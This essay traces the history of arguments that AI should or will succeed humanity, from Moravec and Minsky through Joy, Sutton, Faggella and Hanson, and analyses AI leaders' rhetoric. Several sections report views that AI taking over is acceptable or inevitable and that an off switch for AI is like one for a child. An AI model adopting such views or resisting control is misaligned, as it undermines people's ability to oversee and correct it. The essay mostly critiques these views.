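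He didn't want machines to replace people quickly, though. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), which already used the phrase "worthy successor", he planned a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race. Taxes on automated companies would pay everyone a pension. Only humans would vote, and they would keep the companies obedient through laws built into the software. Anyone who wanted to become superintelligent would have to leave Earth. People would keep real power over Earth while machines took over everything beyond it, at least until the machines returned to take Earth too.

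In *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile in the technology magazine Wired, Charles Platt reports asking Moravec about people who did not care for this sort of progress. Moravec replied, "They'll get used to it!" He expected people to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that talked like a person and seemed to have their interests at heart. Each purchase would be voluntary. In his account, people don't have to be persuaded that humans should give way to machines, because they never face that question.

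Some of Moravec's peers were appalled by his ideas. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay about those ideas.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, brought the metaphor to readers of Scientific American in 1994. He answered the title question of his article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children". In his account, doctors would replace worn-out organs, engineers would then replace the brain part by part, and people would eventually have turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and he credited Moravec with the better way of putting it.

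Minsky also reported how audiences responded to his ideas. While preparing the article, he presented them to several groups and polled the listeners informally. At least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, and they worried about boredom and about outliving their friends. A famous researcher's enthusiasm evidently didn't persuade most of them. His scientist friends, by contrast, mostly wanted to live centuries longer. Minsky didn't give the size of the groups or the wording of his questions, and he asked about lifespan, not about handing the world over to machines.

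The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the merging of humans and machines central to his account of the future. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described humans becoming nearly immortal by joining with robotic technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He usually described this as evolution continuing through technology, with humans remaining part of it. He welcomed this future, though he took its dangers more seriously than his reputation suggests.

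The family image is still in use. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The story comes from one unnamed guest's paraphrase. Altman's 2017 line about designing our own descendants resembles the language of *Mind Children*, though that doesn't show he had read it.

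### Bill Joy breaks ranks

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a major computer company, read the same authors and was alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of Wired, he traces his fears to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, which Joy felt sure understated the danger.

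The passage that troubled Joy most describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so dependent on them that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kulveit and colleagues described a similar process a quarter of a century later. Joy learned only when he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching how they reacted when they found out who wrote it.

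He also flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis gave almost exactly the answer Moravec had given Platt, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy warned that an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot might reproduce itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought a small group with the right knowledge could start the process. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted inspections to verify compliance and a code of conduct for scientists similar to the Hippocratic oath. He also rejected the family metaphor, writing that if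 people downloaded themselves into machines, "the robots would in no sense be our children".

Joy recalled that Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about building things atom by atom, had given him "a sense of calm". It persuaded him that enormous progress was possible and "perhaps inevitable", so he felt less pressure to solve problems in the present. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Drexler's confident vision of the future had made him complacent, but a decade later the visions of Kurzweil and Moravec frightened him into publishing his concerns. This is one man's memory of his own reactions, but it suggests that such talk doesn't always affect people the same way.

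The essay drew a lot of attention. John Markoff (2000), a technology reporter, presented it as a break with a "customarily optimistic and self-congratulatory" industry. Sid Karin (2000), who directed NPACI, an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and mentioned a CNN segment. Wired's editors reported an "overwhelming outpouring" of letters in *Rants & Raves* (2000), though they had reason to play up the response to an essay they had published.

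Technologists mostly attacked Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Max More, a leading transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits), called it unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) and accused Joy of not having read earlier work on the subject. Kurzweil, publicly cast as the optimist to Joy's pessimist, also rejected relinquishment. But in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) he said he shared Joy's concern about technologies that copy themselves, and criticised the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos for being too sceptical about it.

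In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, objected instead that Joy had left society out. They wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial, even though courts, governments, markets and protesters keep redirecting technology. They added that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the disasters they predicted, because their warnings stirred people to act. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid said that leaving society out can make a future driven by technology "seem unavoidable".

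In their reply, they judged that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, but today's language models have long since passed that level. Their point about society doesn't require robots to be stupid, but it does require society to have enough time to respond, which is much less certain if the machines improve quickly.

### Prophets, Californians or engineers with a graph?

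Perhaps this way of speaking arose simply because engineers watched computers improve and expected the trend to continue. Moravec's forecasts fit that account fairly well. In the preface to *Robot* (1998) he recalls arguing in 1978 that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance within ten years. By 1988 he expected it in forty years, on personal computers costing $10,000, and in 1998 he again said forty years, on machines costing $1,000. He admitted that the household robots he had hoped for had not arrived. He gave reasons about hardware and robots for moving his dates, which supports this account even though disappointed prophets move their dates too.

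Moravec, Kurzweil and others welcomed the future they predicted, and trends in computing costs can't explain why. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offered an explanation in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared their popular books with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, he argued, people feel alienated from the world as it is, look forward to a perfect new one and expect to enter it in purified bodies.

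Moravec fits Geraci's theory very well. He complained to Platt that the brain starts to deteriorate just as a scientist begins to figure things out, and he expected future machines to re-create dead humans in simulation. He also said that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. Geraci explains better than a graph does why anyone would treat the end of the human race as good news. His account is less helpful with Turing, who promised nobody any salvation. It is doubtful with Minsky, who dismissed belief in a soul as belief in a "magical spark." Minsky wanted extra centuries to work on more problems, but people can want to live longer without having absorbed any theology.

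In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced this way of speaking much further back. He argued that Christian thinkers since the early Middle Ages had treated the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and that this hope survives in spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. This would explain why enthusiasts in such different fields share an exalted tone, which no trend in computing could explain. But the theory can be applied to almost anyone. Joy's essay mentions Eden, Pandora's box and a Faustian bargain, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer on physicists who "have known sin". If Joy, who wants to stop development, uses religious language just as the man who wants humanity to bow out does, that language can't explain why they disagree.

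Another explanation is political. "The Californian Ideology," a 1995 essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, argued that Silicon Valley had fused the counterculture of the 1960s with free-market economics, and that faith in liberating technology held the two together. This helps explain why Moravec treated public consent as a matter of what people buy, which the graph and the scriptures leave unexplained. It also helps explain why Wired, in *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (1998), called Moravec's vision "awe-inspiring" and promised that people would celebrate their own redundancy.

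Barbrook and Cameron are more convincing about who wanted to hear predictions of machine successors than about who came up with them. They link these ideas to California and free-market ideology. But Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, though he wrote his 1978 article at Stanford, and Minsky and Kurzweil were in Massachusetts. Moravec also wanted heavy corporate taxes, a state pension for all and strict legal control of companies, which conflict with free-market ideology.

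### Did nuclear optimism win people over?

All three theories are about why people make such predictions and enjoy them, not whether confident predictions make the wider public more accepting. Civil nuclear power is an earlier case for examining that second question. Brown and Duguid recall that futurists in the 1950s expected a small nuclear plant in every home and an end to power monopolies. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

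The public accepted nuclear power for about 25 years after Strauss's speech. In a 1994 review of three decades of American polls, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents for most of the 1970s. Support dropped after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Opponents were ahead during the 1980s, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 hardened the opposition.

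It is hard to show that officials' promises about nuclear power created public support for it. Pollsters began asking regularly about nuclear plants only in the 1970s, so there is no good measure of opinion from before the promotion started. Americans in the 1950s also trusted their government more than they later did, and many may have backed reactors simply because the government did. The polls do show that two decades of official optimism did not protect public support for nuclear power once something had visibly gone wrong.

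Brown and Duguid credit protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties with slowing the nuclear industry "to a crawl". Public opposition mattered, but so did money, which they leave out. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had planned for.

Genetically modified crops, which Brown and Duguid also discuss, had no such weakness. Brown and Duguid describe how the technology went from seemingly unstoppable to embattled in about a year, as consumers boycotted the food and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Yet Joy noted that same spring that more than half of the world's soybeans already contained spliced genes. A technology can spread while people disapprove of it, which is a reason not to treat adoption as consent.

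The nuclear comparison has limits. Strauss promised people a technology that would serve them. Nobody claimed that reactors were our descendants or asked humanity to make way for them, so we can use the case to study confident optimism but can learn little from it about talk of succession. Nuclear promoters also played down the danger, whereas most of the lab leaders who talk about losing control are warning against it.

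The technologies also reach people differently. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction, and the neighbours can fight it at every stage. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the newer technologies were commercial and might need little more than knowledge. A country that turned against nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but Kaczynski's passage was about a society that had let machines make its important decisions and might have no such substitute.

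Public opinion on nuclear power also depended on accidents that everyone could see and date. A gradual loss of control over AI might never produce an accident like Three Mile Island, and in that case optimistic predictions about AI could remain credible for much longer than 25 years.

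## Why do some people think humanity should accept successors?

Most people who openly argue for machine successors today work outside the frontier labs. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. In March 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Daniel Faggella runs Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and interviews scientists and philosophers about what should come after humans. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993.

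Sutton mainly argues that succession is inevitable, Faggella that successors could be worth more than we are, and Hanson that they will be our descendants. Someone who rejects one of these arguments could still accept another.

### It is going to happen anyway

Sutton set out his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
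2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore AI, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us.

Patel conceded too much by accepting the whole argument. The first premise is true today, but governments that agreed on little else still banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that AI chief executives generally think nobody can stop the race, and that they are wrong. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he argued that the race depends on huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, so cutting off access would slow it.

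The fourth premise is doubtful among humans, since few countries are run by their cleverest citizens, but it is more plausible between species. The conclusion is also very broad, because "augmented humans" could mean people with better tools who still run their own affairs, in which case humans wouldn't have lost control.

Even if all five statements are true, they don't show that succession would be good. That would also require the premise that we should welcome whatever is inevitable, which Sutton didn't claim to Patel. He said succession could turn out well or badly, and gave separate reasons to feel positive about it. He argued that working out how intelligence works would be a great success, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. He also ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life, because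 living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and change what they make.

Sutton (2026) was less careful in *The future of AI*, the abstract for a talk in Los Angeles on 10 February 2026. He says that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, and that people who see it this way should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This treats a prediction as a reason to welcome what is predicted, but nobody thinks we should be proud that the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

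Faggella makes a better argument from inevitability. Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella expects humanity to fade out fairly soon after AI with broadly human-level abilities arrives. He doubts that we will have much control over this, but thinks we might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Working to soften succession instead of preventing it makes sense only if prevention is hopeless, and people who can influence how succession happens can probably also influence when or whether it happens.

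*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that even people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and want machines to fill the universe have little reason to hurry. It estimates that slower development would lose them, at worst, a few colonised galaxies a year, which is tiny on the scale they care about.

### They could be worth more than we are

Faggella calls what he hopes for a "worthy successor". In the definition that Sutner quotes, it is an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". Elsewhere he has named two conditions for worthiness. The successor must be conscious, and it must be able to keep developing new powers of its own, which he calls autopoiesis. His argument is something like this:

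1. Moral value comes from features such as consciousness, intelligence and the range of things a being can do, and being human adds nothing to it.
2. AI could have far more of these features than humans have.
3. We should prefer the future with more value in it, even if humans lose their place.

Many people would accept part of the first premise. It would be wrong, for example, to torture a conscious alien for fun. It is harder to decide which features matter morally. A chess program can beat every human, yet nobody thinks we wrong it by closing it. If intelligent machines spread through the galaxy but felt nothing, their spread would not be good for anyone. So, contrary to what the definition suggests, capability alone can't produce moral value "subsequently", and the argument depends on whether the machines are conscious.

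The argument for accepting successors works only if their lives would be worth living. They could be conscious and still be miserable, and a galaxy full of suffering would be worse than an empty one.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, appeared on Faggella's podcast in an episode called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The claim in the title depends on whether the machines are conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. An AI trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Humans could therefore step aside for machines that feel nothing, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

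Faggella's conditions for handing the world to a machine rule out an unconscious one, however clever, which makes his position more demanding than many of his critics acknowledge. But the conditions are useful only if somebody can check whether a machine meets them and refuse the handover if it doesn't, and Faggella himself expects humans to have little control by then.

The essay *Alignment and succession*, from the blog No Set Gauge, separates two ideas that are often confused. "Control successionism" is the view that humans shouldn't steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a world could be as good as ours, or better, if AIs were the only beings left to experience it. Someone could hold the first view without the second, for example by wanting wise machines to govern while humans go on living happily under them.

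The same essay argues against the search for a single quantity to maximise. Some technologists say complexity is what matters, but by one standard mathematical measure, random noise is as complex as anything can be. Others choose entropy, a measure of disorder, which is highest in a dispersed cloud of gas. Faggella prefers "potentia", the whole range of powers by which a thing survives and acts. According to the essay, he avoids the problem by inventing a term. The essay compares successionists to someone who promises a better forest made of plastic plants that have more of whatever you say you like about real ones.

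One commenter made a good case that some successors could be wonderful. Someone trying to improve a forest would imagine redwoods with handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes, rather than use plastic. In the same way, a good successor might be an AI so kind and wise that someone would rather leave the future to it than to children of their own. Whether AI companies are likely to build such an AI is a separate question.

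The commenter also said that he wouldn't want to replace every forest on Earth with his better one, because variety is valuable. This is a serious problem for the third premise. If AIs would have very good lives, that would be a reason to create them, but not to get rid of us. Sutton told the Wall Street Journal that our disappearance would be all right if we were really "holding the universe back", but it's hard to see how several billion people on one planet could do that. Perhaps the machines would want the Earth's resources and use them better, but that wouldn't justify taking them from us, just as one family can't take another's house because they would enjoy it more.

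### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in the 1970s when he argued for better treatment of animals, and Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it for siding with humans over machines. Hanson makes a related accusation in his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (excerpted in Panickssery, 2023). He says that people fear AIs partly because they "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind" and partly because they fear change.

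Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, reconstructs the accusation that people who fear future AIs more than future humans are just favouring their own group. According to the accusers, these people expect AIs to be more likely to murder people or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless, but neither is true.

The argument depends nearly entirely on its middle step. Hanson defends that step by saying that companies will design AIs to fit into human social roles, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs much as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the economy to AIs with values like ours. He also doubts that laws will keep protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. They disagree about how AIs will behave, and calling one side prejudiced doesn't settle that,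 because it isn't bigoted to fear someone who likes murdering people. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI are often quite willing to care about digital minds.

The charge of speciesism can also be turned against people who say that humans should make way for machines because machines are smarter. Singer's principle is that similar interests count equally, however intelligent the beings who have them, so it forbids ranking beings by ability, as these people do. The principle gives us a reason to treat a conscious AI decently, but it doesn't give the AI a better claim to the future than ours.

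Sutton's argument about mistreatment is stronger. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. If those systems have experiences and wishes, he is surely right. But people could refuse to enslave AI systems without agreeing to be ruled by them. They could also avoid the problem by not creating such systems until they know how to treat them well.

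Other critics of succession defend favouritism. *Alignment and succession* recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they are the best use of the universe. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, AI researchers and AIs may pursue their own goals too, which could still lead to succession. That may well happen, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to help.

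### They are our children

Hanson makes the fullest case from kinship. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which borrows its title phrase from Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, he says that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". His reasoning goes like this:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
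3. We are giving AIs our culture, including laughter, love, law and markets, and they will pass it on to the AIs they build.
4. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones.
5. So AIs are our descendants, and an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares AIs to people who leave Earth. He thinks it would be confused to keep everybody at home in case the space people eventually outnumber and attack us, because there are no space people yet and they would be our own descendants. He concedes that taking sides might make sense once both groups existed.

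The word "descendant" changes meaning during the argument. Parents evolved to care for their children because children carry their DNA, but culture also passes between strangers. A student in Osaka who reads Aristotle inherits something from him, but nobody would expect his parental instincts to have evolved to make him care about her. The fourth premise is fine if "descendants" means biological descendants, but then AIs aren't descendants. If the word includes everyone who picks up our culture, AIs may qualify, but the evidence about parental instincts no longer supports the conclusion. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, likewise objects that Hanson conflates different kinds of inheritance.

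Hanson answers that cultural evolution now dominates genetic evolution in humans, so culture is the inheritance that matters. Even if he is right, he still needs to explain why anyone should want what natural selection favours. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out that evolution doesn't work for the good of a species. It can spread selfish traits that would make life worse for AIs as well as for us.

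*Why I am not a successionist* uses a story about llamas to test the feeling that successors would be family. Humans evolved from apes gradually, within one lineage. In the story, chimpanzees instead raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, "peacefully sterilized the chimps" and took over the planet. Even if the llamas had learned everything they knew from the chimps, it would be odd to tell the last chimp that her family was thriving.

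One reader of *Alignment and succession* did not share this reaction. He said he felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since neither would share his values. His position is consistent, but it is incompatible with Hanson's argument, which depends on descent being important.

Hanson (2012) had made a simpler version of the comparison. He took a warning that AI might outcompete humans and destroy what they value, and replaced the machines with "descendants" to show that we could say the same about any new generation. One reply was that descendants often reject their ancestors' values but rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate them, and that the old normally die of old age.

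Hanson's deeper reply is that human values will drift a long way even without AI. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't lock in their values, so perhaps we shouldn't try to lock in ours. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad the process that gave them their values wasn't diverted. Even beings who loved suffering would be glad that we hadn't stopped them from existing. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would approve of our values on reflection. Someone might have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and if so, the change was an improvement by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning has driven most changes in values, so he is asking us to accept a future that might horrify us even if we fully understood it. Still, Carlsmith is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue.

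Sutton makes a looser claim of kinship. He told the Wall Street Journal that wanting an off switch for AI is like wanting one for your child. He also told Patel that whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien is "our choice". If we can choose, kinship can't be a fact that obliges us to let AIs take over.

Patel pointed out that even those who are clearly our kin can be frightening. The Nazis were human, and he would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He thought we should give AIs good values without planning their whole lives, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel replied that parents hope to raise honest people without settling that question. Societies also lock up adult children who become violent, so the comparison with a family allows more control than Sutton wants.

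### Who could say yes for everyone?

Towards the end of the same interview, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That condition would be very hard to meet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which describes the successionist position as "Let the Smarter Beings Win", says that most people don't support it and suggests that a strong bias in favour of humans may be the reason.

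Even a large majority in favour might not be enough to justify a permanent handover to AI, and the leaders of frontier labs haven't even won an election. I can volunteer for a dangerous expedition, but not on my neighbours' behalf. Voters can authorise a government to raise taxes or go to war, partly because later voters can remove that government. A permanent handover would take this power away from everyone who came afterwards, including people too young to vote.

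Sutton says that most people already have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. This is largely true, but it's a complaint about how the world works, and it doesn't entitle anyone to take away the influence people still have. He also finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, and recommends working towards local goals, but building humanity's successor is about as far from local as a goal can be.

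His worry about who would stop people from building superintelligence is stronger. At the National University of Singapore he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", as NUS News reported in *Experience beats knowledge*, and warned that central authorities might abuse their power. An authority strong enough to prevent everyone on Earth from building superintelligence could itself be dangerous. That is a reason to limit such an authority carefully, but it doesn't show that anybody has agreed to be replaced.

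Perhaps succession could happen without everyone agreeing to it at once. People might one by one choose AI companions over children, or hand decisions to machines that decide better, much as Moravec expected them to buy one household robot after another. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* notes that humans could lose their power gradually without anyone violating anyone else's property rights. But even if each of those choices were voluntary, someone who never bought a robot would still live in an economy that no longer needed them, without having been asked.

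### How many people believe this?

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price that gave successionists the name "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price was used to dividing AI researchers into optimists, who thought they could make AI serve human interests, and "doomers", who wanted to stop before it killed everyone. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes Price's surprise at finding a third group, who asked what the big deal was. Price came across the view through a post by Sutton on X. He also quotes Faggella and repeats Max Tegmark's story about Page. He calls the view a niche position with influential believers.

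To judge how common the view is, Price relies on Jaron Lanier, the Microsoft computer scientist who said that the believers were few but influential. According to the excerpts on Slashdot, Lanier told him that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties. Some of them thought that people who favour humans over AI had caught a "mind virus", and at conferences he had heard that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Lanier has spent a long time among these people, so his impression is some evidence. But he gives no numbers, and people say startling things at parties that they wouldn't act on.

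The headline of Landymore's article overstates this evidence. Sutton is open about his opinions, and he told Price that human extinction would be acceptable only under a certain condition. Landymore also notes that Sutton isn't in charge at a big technology company.

Krueger (2026) told the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics on 2 February that companies keep building AI because they think somebody else will if they don't, and because they want to make a lot of money. Tegmark, another witness at the meeting, had spoken of AI as a new species, and Krueger said that some people also want to usher in that species and "see humanity replaced by AI". He called this an "incredibly antisocial attitude" and said that various people in the industry had made many public comments to that effect.

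Krueger didn't name any of them in that answer. He has worried about extinction since about 2012 and wants much tighter regulation, so he has long experience of the field and a reason to stress its worst opinions. Public comments can be checked, unlike remarks at a dinner, and none of the nine lab leaders whose statements appear above has publicly called for AI to replace humanity. If Krueger's "many" is accurate, the comments must come mainly from other people in the industry. He also said that the companies' chief executives are scared of what they are building, which doesn't suggest that they want it to replace us.

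*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and finds 20 optimistic chains on whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. In the largest group, six chains, five speakers argue that AI will help save humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In another four chains, four speakers argue that AI will carry life beyond Earth, which is closer to Faggella's hope. The counts come from a small number of speakers, so they can't show what share of AI researchers would accept replacement, but they do show that optimism about AI often has nothing to do with replacing anyone.

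The view seems to be even rarer among philosophers. In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who opposes the view, gives his impression that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of it he describes, and that those who examine the reasons for it find clear mistakes. Another commenter thinks most successionists reached their view by reasoning about value and consciousness, even if the conclusion also comforts them.

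A small number of believers could still matter a great deal if they build the technology. In a podcast interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the guest argues that very few people can build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs may shape decisions that affect everybody. The guest was troubled that prominent people couldn't even agree that humans should stay in control.

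## How does the wording make succession sound natural or settled?

Robin Hanson argued in five steps that AIs are our descendants, while Sam Altman simply called them that in a 2017 blog post. Readers can look for a weak step in an argument, but they can easily accept a description without noticing that it contains a claim. Linguists look for such claims using critical discourse analysis, the close study of how wording reflects and supports power and belief.

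### Fairclough's three stages

Norman Fairclough, a linguist at Lancaster University, popularised the method in his 1989 book *Language and Power*. In *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse* (1993), he explains that it looks for connections between language and power that "may well be unclear to those involved". An analyst works through three stages:

1. Description covers the text itself: which words the author chose, who is the subject of each verb, and how firmly the author states each claim.
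2. Interpretation covers how the author came to produce the text and what readers could make of it, given what they already know.
3. Explanation covers why people in the author's position talk like this, and what the talk might do to relations of power.

Fairclough's own example is the university that calls its students consumers. To describe the text, an analyst would pick out that word and the sales language around it. To interpret it, she might point out that readers associate consumers with shops, so they may start to think of a degree as a purchase. To explain it, she would connect the word with efforts to run public services like markets. In *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning*, Fairclough calls the comparison a false analogy and says that students can come to believe it and act on it.

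Fairclough argues that a claim is most powerful when people stop recognising it as a claim. For example, politicians argue about how to restore economic growth but seldom ask whether an economy has to grow. Discourse analysts call this naturalisation. It differs from normalisation, in which people still see a view as a view but no longer find it unacceptable. If people came to treat AI's succession as natural in this sense, they would argue about when and on what terms it would happen, but hardly anyone would ask whether it had to happen.

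### Counting faith in technology

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, combined this kind of reading with counting to study how far the people who fund and direct AI express that doctrine. The doctrine is an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems.

He identified 19 such people: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of venture capital firms. They came from the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, the chipmaker Nvidia, and investors in OpenAI or Anthropic. He added Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because of their influence. He then gathered 32 book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words each. From these he kept two texts by each of the seven authors who had written most, and most often, on the subject: Altman, Dario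 Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

Pérez-Urbina labelled them sentence by sentence. His sample sentence, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets two labels, one for presenting technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress and one for promising a utopian future. He also labelled how authors respond to worries about AI. Dismissing a worry counts in favour of the doctrine, while admitting a risk or proposing a remedy that isn't technological counts against it. He converted the counts to labels per thousand words, multiplied each by a weight of 1 or 2, and added them up into two totals, PRO and ANTI. Two formulas then summarise each text:

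adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

Adherence is positive when a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 when the two totals are equal.

His worked example uses an imaginary text of 2,000 words. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress, or three per thousand words, and four put efficiency first, or two per thousand. The progress label has a weight of 2 and the efficiency label a weight of 1, so they contribute (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8. He supposes that responses to worries add 2, making PRO 10, and that ANTI is 5. Adherence is then 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 / (10 + 5), or 0.33.

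The weight of 2 is his own judgement. He gives it to the beliefs he considers central to the doctrine and to the most forceful ways of handling a worry. Suppose that both labels in the example had a weight of 1 and everything else stayed the same. PRO would be 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so adherence would fall from 5 to 2 and balance would rise to 5/12, or 0.42. The text would look much less committed to the doctrine although nobody had changed a word of it. (Anyone who reweighted the whole scheme would have to adjust ANTI too, which could narrow the gap or widen it.)

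Pérez-Urbina doesn't report whether his ranking of the 14 texts would stay the same with different weights, or whether a second person would have labelled the sentences as he did. He warns that the scores are rough guides for choosing which texts to read closely, not measurements of what anyone believes.

His finding about which ideas go together depends less on the weights. Ten of the 14 texts both promise a utopian future and present technology as what drives progress. The combination is effective because the promise of universal prosperity gives readers a reason to want the technology, and presenting progress as unstoppable lets the author avoid showing that this particular technology will deliver. Anyone who asks for a delay then seems to be keeping everyone else from a better life.

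Pérez-Urbina also found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the writers acknowledged some danger and then explained it away, justified it or offered a solution that supported the doctrine. The exception was "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which Andreessen acknowledged no concerns. Pérez-Urbina regards the move from risk to technical fix as insidious because repeating it makes more technology seem the only sensible response to harm from technology. His judgment is a little harsh, since most responsible writers who raise a danger go on to say what they would do about it. The pattern is worrying only if their answer is nearly always a technical one.

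The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but Andreessen's two were extreme and one-sided. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. His "Machines of Loving Grace" has plenty of utopian hope, but Pérez-Urbina groups it with a 2024 article by Suleyman as "Benign Techno-Optimism", because both authors also challenge the idea that technology brings progress by itself.

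Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly in favour in 2025. But two texts per author are weak evidence of a change of mind, and Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that the occasion may explain a difference. Amodei, for example, gave his 2023 remarks at a government summit on AI safety, where utopian promises would have been out of place.

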